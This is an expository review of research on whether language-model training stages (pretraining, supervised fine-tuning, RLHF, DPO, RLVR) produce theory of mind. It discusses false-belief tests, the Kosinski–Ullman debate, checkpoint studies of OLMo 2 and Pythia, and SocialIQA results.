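# Can pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF give language models social understanding?

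## What social understanding means, how it is tested and how language models are trained

Social understanding is the ability to infer what other people know, believe, want, feel and intend, and to use those inferences to predict what they will do, answer questions about them and decide how to act towards them. People rely on it when they break bad news, bargain over a price or wonder why a friend has gone quiet. Users bring many questions about situations like these to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models.

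Any social understanding a language model has comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Developers first train the model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that people prefer or that pass a rule-based check for correctness. Researchers disagree about whether this process can teach a model to reason about minds, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they define the ability differently.

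### What "having it" can mean

Psychologists have been defining social understanding for a century, mostly under the name of social intelligence. Thorndike (1920) defined it as understanding and managing people and behaving wisely towards them. Goleman (2007) separated social awareness (sensing what others feel and think) from social facility (using that awareness to deal with them well). In *PerSo*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) draw on these definitions to describe a cognitive part (inferring beliefs, emotions and intents) and a behavioural part (choosing actions that reach a social goal). *SocialArena* (2026) adds that a model should keep to one role throughout an interaction, a condition that hardly arises for people.

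Theory of mind is the part of social understanding that involves attributing mental states to others and using them to predict behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes prediction possible. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas, and then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had understood what the actor wanted. But they also suggested that she could have met similar problems before and chosen the picture that completed a familiar sequence. They conceded that this first experiment could not show which explanation was right.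 The same doubt is stronger for language models, because developers train them to complete sequences.

Social understanding can mean being able to answer questions about minds, predict what people do, or act well towards them. Zamani and colleagues built a test that shows how these abilities differ. They took threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. Identifying the belief or feeling expressed in a poster's reply to a comment is a form of recognition, and most earlier tests of language models go no further. Forecasting the poster's state of mind before the reply exists is a different task. A third task is to say which of two comments won the delta, which Zamani and colleagues treat as a test of choosing an effective action. This is still some way from acting, because the model judges two finished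 comments and doesn't have to write one to a person who can reply.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A good salesman may handle an angry customer well but be unable to say what the customer believed. Someone may predict that a neighbour will leave the house at eight without knowing why. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls predicting others "literal theory of mind" and adapting one's own behaviour to a particular other agent "functional theory of mind". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this difference as one between knowing and doing.

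### One story and its questions

Most tests of theory of mind derive from the false-belief test, which checks whether someone can say what a person with a false belief will do or think. Wimmer and Perner introduced it for children in 1983, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The best-known version uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

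The right answer is the basket, because that is where Sally last saw the marble. Children under four tend to name the box, where the marble really is. To answer correctly, a child has to distinguish what Sally believes from what is true and use her belief to predict where she will look.

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the order of a question as the number of mental states one must attribute to answer it. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order one. The nesting can continue, though Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps already make people uncomfortable.

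In the original story, the second-order question is a weak test because someone can answer it correctly without considering what Anne thinks. Anne knows that Sally was out, so she expects Sally to look in the basket, which is where Sally will look. The first-order and second-order questions have different answers only if Anne is wrong about what Sally knows, for instance because Sally watched through the window without Anne noticing.

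| What Sally sees | Where is the marble? | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: she is out of the room | Box | Basket | Basket |
| The move, in plain view of Anne | Box | Box | Box |
| The move, through a window, with Anne unaware | Box | Box | Basket |

The middle row is the true-belief control. It keeps the story as close as possible to the original but lets Sally see the move, so her belief is correct and the right answer becomes the box. Without this control, a person or a model can pass by using a shortcut, a surface rule that gives right answers without any reasoning about a mind. Two such rules are "name the first place mentioned" and "name the place where the marble isn't". Both give "basket", which is right in the false-belief story but wrong when Sally has watched the move. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes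 involved in belief reasoning* describes a nonverbal test for patients with brain damage that includes four true-belief trials alongside its eight false-belief trials for this reason. A patient who always picks the box opposite the one a woman in the video points to would pass the false-belief trials but fail the true-belief trials.

A subtler shortcut does take into account what Sally saw. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes it as the rule that someone who has not seen something does not know it, and someone who does not know it acts wrongly. In the original story, the rule gives the correct answer, the basket, because there are only two containers and the wrong one is also where Sally believes the marble to be. But suppose that Sally watches the move, steps out for a minute and cannot see the marble when she returns. A child who follows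 the rule considers only what Sally can see on her return, concludes that she doesn't know where the marble is, and predicts that she will look in the basket, although she knows it is in the box.

Children do make this mistake. Before about four, they tend to pass the true-belief control and fail the false-belief test. From about four the pattern reverses, and they don't reliably pass both until they are eight to ten. William Fabricius takes this as a sign that children of four and five have the rule about seeing but no concept of belief yet. Schidelko and Rakoczy think that the children have the concept but the control question confuses them. Everyone present has watched the marble move, so the children assume that an adult who asks about it must have some other reason for asking.

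To decide between these accounts, they tested 165 children aged four to seven. The most informative stories had two characters, one with a true belief who had gone out and come back, and one with a false belief. A child following the rule about seeing would predict that both characters go to the wrong place, and so would get only half of the questions right. The children mostly answered both correctly. Fabricius objected that the youngest of them had done no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) replied in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* that this count included children who had failed an ordinary false-belief test beforehand, and that among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75 percent right. They grant that the analysis was exploratory and that children who have the concept may still sometimes fall back on the simpler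 rule.

The dispute also applies to language models, which researchers have mostly tested with these same stories. A model that passes the false-belief question and fails the control may lack any grasp of belief, or may have taken an oddly obvious question for a trick. Right answers about two characters with different beliefs in the same story are much harder to explain without some grasp of belief. Some test-builders have made scoring stricter for similar reasons. Chen and colleagues describe one such score for ToMi, a collection of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, which counts a story as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

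### How developers train a language model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a company rejected her after four interviews. The chatbot asks how she is doing, and she writes "I'm fine". She may be hurt and hiding it, she may not want to talk about it, or she may really be fine. What a model can learn about such a moment depends on its training data and on what its training rewards.

**Pretraining.** A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". In pretraining the model goes through an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

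L = − [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

To calculate the loss, we take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, reverse the sign, and add up the results over the whole text. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training changes the model's parameters (its internal numbers) in many small steps to reduce the loss.

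Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to respond to a user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

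The pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts the words of a text. In novels, film scripts and forum posts, the words after "I'm fine" can depend on what the speaker feels. A novel might continue with "she said, and went on scrubbing the same plate". Tracking the character's feelings helps a model give those words a higher probability, which lowers the loss. Sometimes the speaker states the feeling later, as in a blog post that reads "I told everyone I was fine. I wasn't." But the feeling is not labelled, and a model can also lower its loss by learning that fictional characters who say "I'm fine" after bad news usually go on to show that they are not. The loss does not favour understanding the speaker's mind over learning many such patterns.

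**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** All training after pretraining goes by the name of post-training, and it usually begins here. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. The loss is the same as before, except that it counts only the tokens of the chosen answer y, given the prompt x:

L = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ]

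Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way, with a team of 40 contractors and about 13,000 training prompts. They did so because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

A contractor might write this reply to the rejected applicant: "Four interviews is a lot to put in for a no. Do you want to talk about it, or look at what's next?" The contractor has presumably guessed that she is disappointed and might not want to say so. That guess shapes the reply, but the training data contain only the reply's words. An equally tactful reply in different words would count as a worse prediction.

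**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and RLHF makes use of this. In Ouyang and colleagues' version the labelers ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes its usual construction: developers take the fine-tuned model, remove the last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, and train the rest to give a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

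P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [ exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B) ]

The predicted chance that people choose A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when A leads by one point, and about 88 percent when A leads by two. Developers fit the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

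Then comes the reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the model it started from, the aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The second term penalises the model for drifting from the starting model. It grows as the model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The number β sets the penalty's weight; *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports using 0.05 in most runs. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so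 a model trained on its scores alone would eventually produce answers that score well but that no person would want.

In the example, a rater might see the reply about the four interviews next to "Great to hear! Anything else I can help with?" and choose the first. The training signal is only this choice, without the reason for it. The rater has never met the applicant and may have picked what she herself would like to hear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and the researchers themselves. If a developer collects ratings from users instead, the applicant judges the reply herself, but her rating records how she liked the answer, not how she felt about the job.

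**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** fits the language model directly to the human choices, without a separate reward model. It uses β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] as the score of an answer in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO provides the same information about the applicant as RLHF does, namely that a rater preferred one reply to the other.

RLHF and DPO are together called preference training. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, whereas SFT mostly teaches format and basic instruction following.

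**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** Here a rule replaces the reward model. In the simplest case

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

and the model again learns to make high-scoring answers more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with the known solution or run the code. No rule of this kind can check whether a reply to "I'm fine" was kind. A developer who wants to use RLVR on the case has to turn it into a question with an answer key, such as "What does the user most likely feel: relief, disappointment or boredom?", with disappointment as the key. The model then gets a clear signal about a state of mind, which none of the other methods provides. But the key is the question-writer's opinion, and it will be wrong for the applicant who really was fine. And because the rule looks only at the final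 answer, a model that reasons about her four interviews earns the same reward as one that has noticed that the keys in this dataset are nearly always negative feelings.

### Where the views part

Some researchers hold that learning to predict human writing is enough for social understanding, since what people write depends on what they think and want. Others argue that written text leaves out much of what people learn from. Some think that training on questions with right answers can teach social understanding, and some suspect that training on human approval teaches models to please people without understanding them. Others look beyond these standard methods. Some of them hold that models have to learn by interacting with others, and some that models need a built-in method for reasoning about minds. Several of these views could be true together. Their proponents disagree about whether post-training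 makes models better or worse at predicting people, whether a model's answers about minds are consistent with one another, and whether models that answer correctly also act accordingly.

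## The view that learning to predict human writing is enough

The view that prediction is enough rests on the link between what people write and what they believe and want. A tenant who writes to her landlord about a leak believes that a pipe is dripping, wants it mended and expects him to read the letter. Anyone who knew this could guess much of the letter without reading it. So a model that becomes very good at predicting text may have had to learn something about the minds of the people who wrote it. Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford, argues in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (Dolan, 2025) that predicting people's words requires modelling the processes that produce them.

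As in the "I'm fine" example, keeping track of a character's mind can lower the pretraining loss. Suppose that in a story John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes back, and the text reads "John goes to get the cat from the". The writer knows what John missed and continues with "basket". A model that keeps track only of the cat might give that word a probability of 0.1, which adds 2.3 to the loss. A model that also keeps track of what John saw might give it 0.9, which adds 0.1. But if such a word comes up once in a thousand tokens, the average loss per token falls by only about 0.002, so we should expect a model to learn this long after grammar, which helps it with every sentence.

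Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adds that ordinary language is full of differing beliefs. To interpret "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to recognize that Akasha may not be happy and that Floriane may not think so. He also notes that children with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late, while those who join in family discussions tend to do better at it. He adds that language models had already learned translation and arithmetic without anyone planning it.

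A common reply is that these models are "just next-token predictors". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that this dismissal itself needs justifying. The phrase describes what training rewards but leaves open what a model has learned to predict well. Maarten Sap and colleagues object instead that static text leaves out much of what people learn from. But most of the dispute has been about whether the models have any social understanding at all.

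### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's changes

Kosinski first posted his paper in February 2023, under the title *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Half of his tasks were Sally-Anne stories like the one about the cat. The others used a misleading container. In one, for example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The model had to continue sentences such as "She believes that the bag is full of". The best model in the first version, a GPT-3.5 model called davinci-003, solved 90 percent of the tasks. Kosinski argued that we must either grant such models theory of mind or doubt the tests that psychologists use on children.

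In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of these stories and changed a detail in each so that the character no longer had any reason to hold the false belief, but the model still attributed that belief to the character.

| Change to the story | Wrong belief attributed | Probability the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam: chocolate | 95% |
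| Sam cannot read | Sam: chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes him | Sam: chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam: chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are made of glass and clear plastic | John: first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks round | John: basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John: basket | 97% |
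| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | Mark: basket | 99% |

The model wasn't even consistent about the transparent bag. When the sentence to complete was "She loves eating", it favoured popcorn.

Ullman thinks that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine got a hundred small multiplications right but could not do 213 × 261, we would conclude that it had memorised answers, and we wouldn't give it 99 percent for multiplication. Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of his forty tasks, and that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability. He also suggested that the model might have failed because it didn't understand transparency, much as a poor child may fail an intelligence test because they don't know what a regatta is.

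Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested that kind of explanation by changing the transparent-container story a little at a time. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This helps Kosinski's case less than it may seem to, because inferring what a person knows from what she can see is a large part of what the false-belief test is meant to measure. Transparency also does not explain the answer about Mark.

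Kosinski later made his tests much stricter. In the final version, each of the forty tasks has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed copy of all four, with two sentences to complete for each. A model passes a task only if it gets all sixteen right, which random guessing between two words would achieve about once in 65,000 attempts. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended soon afterwards. Davinci-003's score fell from 90 percent to 60 when Kosinski corrected the stories, and to 20 when he added the controls. GPT-4, a newer model, fell only from 95 to 75 percent, about the level of six-year-olds. The stricter tests therefore undermined most of the original evidence for emergence, but GPT-4's score gave the claim new support.

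### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) suspected something similar of language models. They tested fifteen models on six sets of social questions, and wrote several altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories, much as Ullman had done. GPT-4 got 97.5 percent right on the original cat-and-basket type. It got none right when the containers were transparent, and none when "in" was changed to "on". An older model, davinci-002, did worse than GPT-4 on the original type but got 67 and 71 percent right on these two changes.

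GPT-4 handled information that the story spelled out but failed when it had to work out for itself what the character could see, which would explain why it did so well in one study and so badly in the other. In Kosinski's controls, Sam explicitly looks in the bag or hears from a cousin what is in it, and none of the containers are transparent. Shapira and colleagues likewise found GPT-4 right 83 percent of the time when someone had told the character about the move.

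Shapira and colleagues suggest that because people seldom write down the obvious, a model trained on their writing may predict surprising events. A story in which someone looks at a clear bag of popcorn and correctly believes that it holds popcorn is hardly worth telling, and when a writer mentions a false label, it usually misleads somebody. If so, the model's wrong answers could be quite good predictions of how such a story would continue. That is a difficulty for the view that prediction is enough, because people are selective in what they write about each other, and a model that predicted their writing perfectly would still make mistakes about people. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that post-training contributes, because models trained to be helpful may treat every detail of a prompt as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

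*PNAS* published the final version of Kosinski's paper in 2024. In a critical letter published there the next year, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to research on animals, where a single success is rarely conclusive and researchers have to build a case from different kinds of evidence. They think the sudden jump in scores makes it likely that developers had trained the newer models on theory-of-mind tasks. One sign of this would be a model attributing false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance when the container is transparent. They ask for tests whose whole pattern is new, since a model could still solve an old plot with new names and objects by recognizing the pattern.

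Ullman and Shapira had already observed that sign, but it doesn't show where the habit came from, since a model could learn it from deliberate training or from stories on the internet. Shapira and colleagues had similarly argued that nobody can test claims of emergence without seeing the training data, which OpenAI does not publish for GPT-4. Kosinski accepts that models have been trained on many similar stories and says he expects the ability to arise this way.

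Even a perfect score on theory-of-mind tests would not end the disagreement. Kosinski thinks a machine that behaves as if it had theory of mind matters in practice, whatever happens inside it. Ullman holds that we may judge a machine partly by how it gets its answers, and that a test can therefore be valid for children but not for language models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the growing number of tests has not brought convergence.

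### Deeper nesting

Ullman's changes concern single beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tests how far models can follow beliefs about beliefs. The group, led by Google researchers, wrote seven new stories of about 200 words each, on subjects such as infidelity and rivalry at work. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about the characters' states of mind and ten statements of similar length about facts. The researchers collected 29,259 answers from people in Britain, each of whom judged one statement.

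On the most deeply nested statements, GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time and people 82 percent. The researchers call these statements sixth-order, but they include the reader's own state of mind in the count, so the statements are fifth-order in the sense used so far. Both figures are based on 56 judgements, from fourteen statements in four conditions, and the difference is six judgements. The human figure is the share of those judgements that most people got right, not a typical person's score. The group tested GPT-4 in January 2024, and it is now an old model.

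The Google models in the study are more informative about pretraining, because PaLM had only been pretrained, while Flan-PaLM is the same kind of model after fine-tuning on instructions. Flan-PaLM came close to the human level, but PaLM never got above 65 percent at any depth, where guessing would give 50. Trouble with the question format probably doesn't explain PaLM's low scores, since it did well on the factual statements, which have the same format. On the statements about minds, its answers depended on whether the question offered "true" or "false" first, as Street and colleagues note. Either pretraining had not given PaLM the ability, or it had left the ability in a form that this test couldn't bring out.

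### Following models through training

Studying what pretraining contributes requires models with public training data and checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested two such families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, on 192 short passages that Trott and others had published in 2023. In one example, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David is away in half the versions and watches her move it in the other half. The last sentence, left unfinished, is either "David thinks the wine is in the" (the explicit version) or "David goes to get the wine from the" (the implicit one). The passages also vary the order in which they mention the two places, so a model cannot succeed by always picking the first or the last.

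The model doesn't have to answer a question. Rivière and colleagues read off the probabilities that it gives to the two places and calculate

log₂ [ p(starting place) / p(final place) ]

A positive number means that the model favours the garage, which is right if David was away and wrong if he watched.

Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 rose above chance, and they did so late in pretraining. Neither size nor data was enough alone. Pythia models stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters, after training on about 300 billion tokens. The smallest OLMo 2, with 1 billion parameters, also stayed at chance despite training on 4 trillion. The 13-billion-parameter model, which did best, had been trained on 5 trillion tokens by the end of the main stage of pretraining. That is orders of magnitude more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so these models make less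 efficient use of language than children do.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 passed 80 percent on a broad test of grammar within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Grammar should come first if attending to beliefs lowers the loss only occasionally.

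Rivière and colleagues also asked when the models could report where the object was at the start of a scene, where it was at the end, and who put it in each place. The passage states these facts, but David's belief has to be inferred from them and from his absence. To work out where David will look, a reader must first know where the wine was and where it went. In the 13-billion model, accuracy about the two places rose earlier and higher than false-belief accuracy. That is encouraging, because a model that relied on a memorised ending would not need to learn the facts first.

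But the model's answers don't form a coherent account of the scene. It could usually say who had moved the object, but when asked who had put it in its first place, it tended to name the mover again. It also got Marta's belief wrong. She moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is whether or not David does. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage, and did so more strongly when David didn't know where the wine was. Ullman found the same mistake in GPT-3.5 when he asked about Mark and the cat. A reader who had worked out David's belief by tracking who saw what would be very unlikely to get Marta's wrong.

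### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) from six families. They searched OLMo 2's training data for the passages and found none, so OLMo 2 cannot have memorised the answers. The table, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how often each size of OLMo 2, at the end of pretraining, favoured the starting place. A model that always followed David's belief would score 100 when he missed the move and 0 when he watched it.

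| OLMo 2 size | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", watched it | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", watched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scores 94 percent on the standard false-belief question with "thinks". But it gives the same answer 81 percent of the time when David has watched Marta move the wine, which makes that answer wrong. Much of its score came from the word "thinks", and without this true-belief control the score would have been mistaken for evidence that the model understands belief.

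English usage may explain this. If we know that Bo went to the store and that Alex is aware of it, we say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that we are unsure, or that Alex is wrong. A model trained on enough English will learn that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that people are open to a similar effect on this test, citing *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, in which Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models. So the model has learned a real pattern in how people write, and in large models this pattern often outweighs the story's details about David.

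To test whether the word "thinks" drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal activity of the post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took the difference between its activity on the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the same passages, and added it while the model processed a passage from a different scenario. The model then did better on "goes to get" passages in which David had missed the move, and worse on those in which he had watched it. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects.

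Across all 17 models, larger models tended to give better answers about false beliefs and worse answers about true beliefs. The base models struggled mainly with the false-belief passage that used "goes to get", and instruction tuning partly fixed this. Rivière and colleagues found the same pattern in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where SFT and DPO helped most in this condition. The model had scored only slightly above chance there before. They call the improvement marked but show it only in a plot, without exact numbers. Scores on the "thinks" passages hardly changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training made the 32-billion-parameter model's answers about true beliefs considerably worse.

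Further tuning for reasoning raised overall accuracy but made the models worse on false-belief passages without the word "thinks" and on true-belief passages. The test may be unfair to these models, because it measures the probabilities directly after the passage, before a reasoning model can reason in writing. Reasoning models hold up better when researchers alter the stories, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026).

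### What pretraining alone has given

We can also use the table to roughly separate the habit from the understanding. A habit of naming the starting place raises the figures for both kinds of story, so the gap between them shows how much the model's answer depends on what David saw. With "goes to get", the gap grows from 2 points in the smallest model to 4, then 44, then 58 in the largest. Pretraining on text produced this dependence without any post-training and without these passages in the data. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models learn nothing about belief, and Kosinski's expectation was right to that extent.

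It falls well short of the ability he described in 2023. With "thinks", the gap reaches only 33 points in the largest model, and the 13-billion model, which does better than most on the usual test, does not distinguish what Marta knows from what David knows. It is unclear whether more pretraining would fix this. Between 13 and 32 billion parameters, wrong answers about David when he had watched fell from 81 to 65 percent with "thinks" but rose from 10 to 25 percent with "goes to get". Rivière and colleagues conclude that text was enough to make these models sensitive to beliefs but not to make them reliable. They leave open what larger models might do, and neither they nor Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested a base model with more than 70 billion parameters.

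## The view that written text leaves out what people learn from

If pretraining on text makes models sensitive to beliefs but not reliable, the text may be part of the reason. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) note that children learn language by talking with people who answer, frown or ask them what they mean. A language model learns mainly from what the researchers call static text: news articles, books, Wikipedia pages and other self-contained documents written for a general audience. They argue that four gaps in this text limit what a model can learn from it about people.

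### What static text lacks

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Someone who emails "I got the job! Calling Mum now" doesn't explain that people are pleased to get jobs, or that mothers like to hear about it. Linguists call this reporting bias. It also makes unusual things look common, because people are more likely to mention them. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) point out that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. A model that learned only which words go together would predict that most bananas are green.

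Text also leaves out the words a writer rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. Suppose someone asks where Taylor lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the U.S." The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the city or doesn't want to name it, since otherwise the answer would have been more specific. This inference depends on what the speaker could have said instead, which the text doesn't include.

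A reader of static text also doesn't see how the words affected anyone. Someone who jokes at lunch about a colleague's divorce sees her face fall, and learns something about her. A columnist's joke looks the same on the page whether it amused people or hurt them. Sap and colleagues say that a model therefore learns from all texts as if readers had understood them equally well.

The last gap is the thoughts of people a text doesn't focus on. According to centering theory, a linguistic account of how texts hold together, most text focuses on one person at a time. A novel about a woman leaving her husband may have pages about her doubts and one line about the lawyer who draws up the papers. A model trained on such stories gets much more information about what protagonists think than about what the people around them think.

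### GPT-3's results in 2022

Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on two sets of questions, one of which was SocialIQA. Each SocialIQA item contains a one- or two-sentence description of an everyday situation, a question about what someone wanted, feels or will do next, and three possible answers. The researchers counted the answer to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its choice. After seeing 35 solved examples, the largest version got 55 percent right, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and scored more than 30 percentage points below people.

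The other set was ToMi, the computer-generated Sally-Anne stories. GPT-3 never scored above 60 percent on questions about what a character believed, even with only two places to choose from. It scored 90 to 100 percent on questions about where the object was or had been, so it could follow the events. When it had seen only a few examples, it tended to name the object's latest location, whether or not the character had watched the move. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake in Ullman's tests, attributing false beliefs to characters who had none.

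On SocialIQA, GPT-3 also scored 5 to 15 points lower on questions about someone other than the main character. In one of them, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children for the summer, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. The right answer is to let Aubrey know that she is appreciated. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want.

Low scores like these fit the argument, but they also fit other explanations. Sap and colleagues did not compare models trained on different kinds of text, and a model that had not learned enough would also have done badly. The weaker answers about secondary characters are more specific evidence, though Sap and colleagues grant that GPT-3 may just have had trouble working out who a pronoun referred to.

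### Later scores on everyday situations

Sap and colleagues thought that scale alone was "likely not the most effective way" to build socially aware systems, and they didn't expect drastically different results from models larger than GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 had done only slightly better than the smaller ones. But their appendix included a counterexample, a larger base model called PaLM that got 73 percent on SocialIQA.

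Later models scored higher, and some of their remaining errors came from faulty questions. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, checked all 1,954 questions by hand and judged 29.5 percent of them faulty. Some were duplicates, some attributed an action to the wrong person, and some had several equally good answers. On the sound questions, GPT-3 scored 63 percent, GPT-4 scored 90 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 92. The human score of 87 percent comes from the full set, including the faulty questions, so these results don't show that o1 outperforms people.

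GPT-4 and o1 both had post-training, so their scores do not isolate what pretraining contributed. Scores from base models come closer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports SocialIQA scores of 71 to 87 percent for 24 base models. Most of the base models in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) score between 79 and 83 percent.

| Who answered | Stage of training | Score on all of SocialIQA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | Base model | 55% | Sap and colleagues |
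| PaLM | Base model | 73% | Sap and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Post-trained | 81% | Mousavi and colleagues |
| o1 | Post-trained | 80% | Mousavi and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Base model | 84% | *Olmo 3* |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | Base model | 87% | *Olmo 3* |
| People | – | 87% | Mousavi and colleagues |

Oddly, a base model, Qwen 2.5, did better than o1. If it answered the same questions and was as good as o1 on the sound ones, it must have matched the answer key on about three-quarters of the faulty ones, compared with about half for o1. That would suggest it had learned something about the dataset as well as about people. This is quite possible, since OpenAI acknowledged that test data containing SocialIQA questions had ended up in GPT-4's training data. The term "base model" has also become looser. Olmo 3's developers, for example, finish pretraining with a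 mix of 100 billion tokens that includes question-answering and instruction-following examples.

The way researchers ask the questions has also changed. In 2022 GPT-3 scored each answer separately, whereas the newer base models see all three and pick a letter. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses separate scoring, and its models, which have up to 3 billion parameters, get only 43 to 55 percent. The best of them matches GPT-3 at about a sixtieth of its size, which is progress, but results from models this small don't show how a large modern model would do with separate scoring. However, GPT-3 did no better than chance when it had to pick a letter, so the newer base models can do something it could not.

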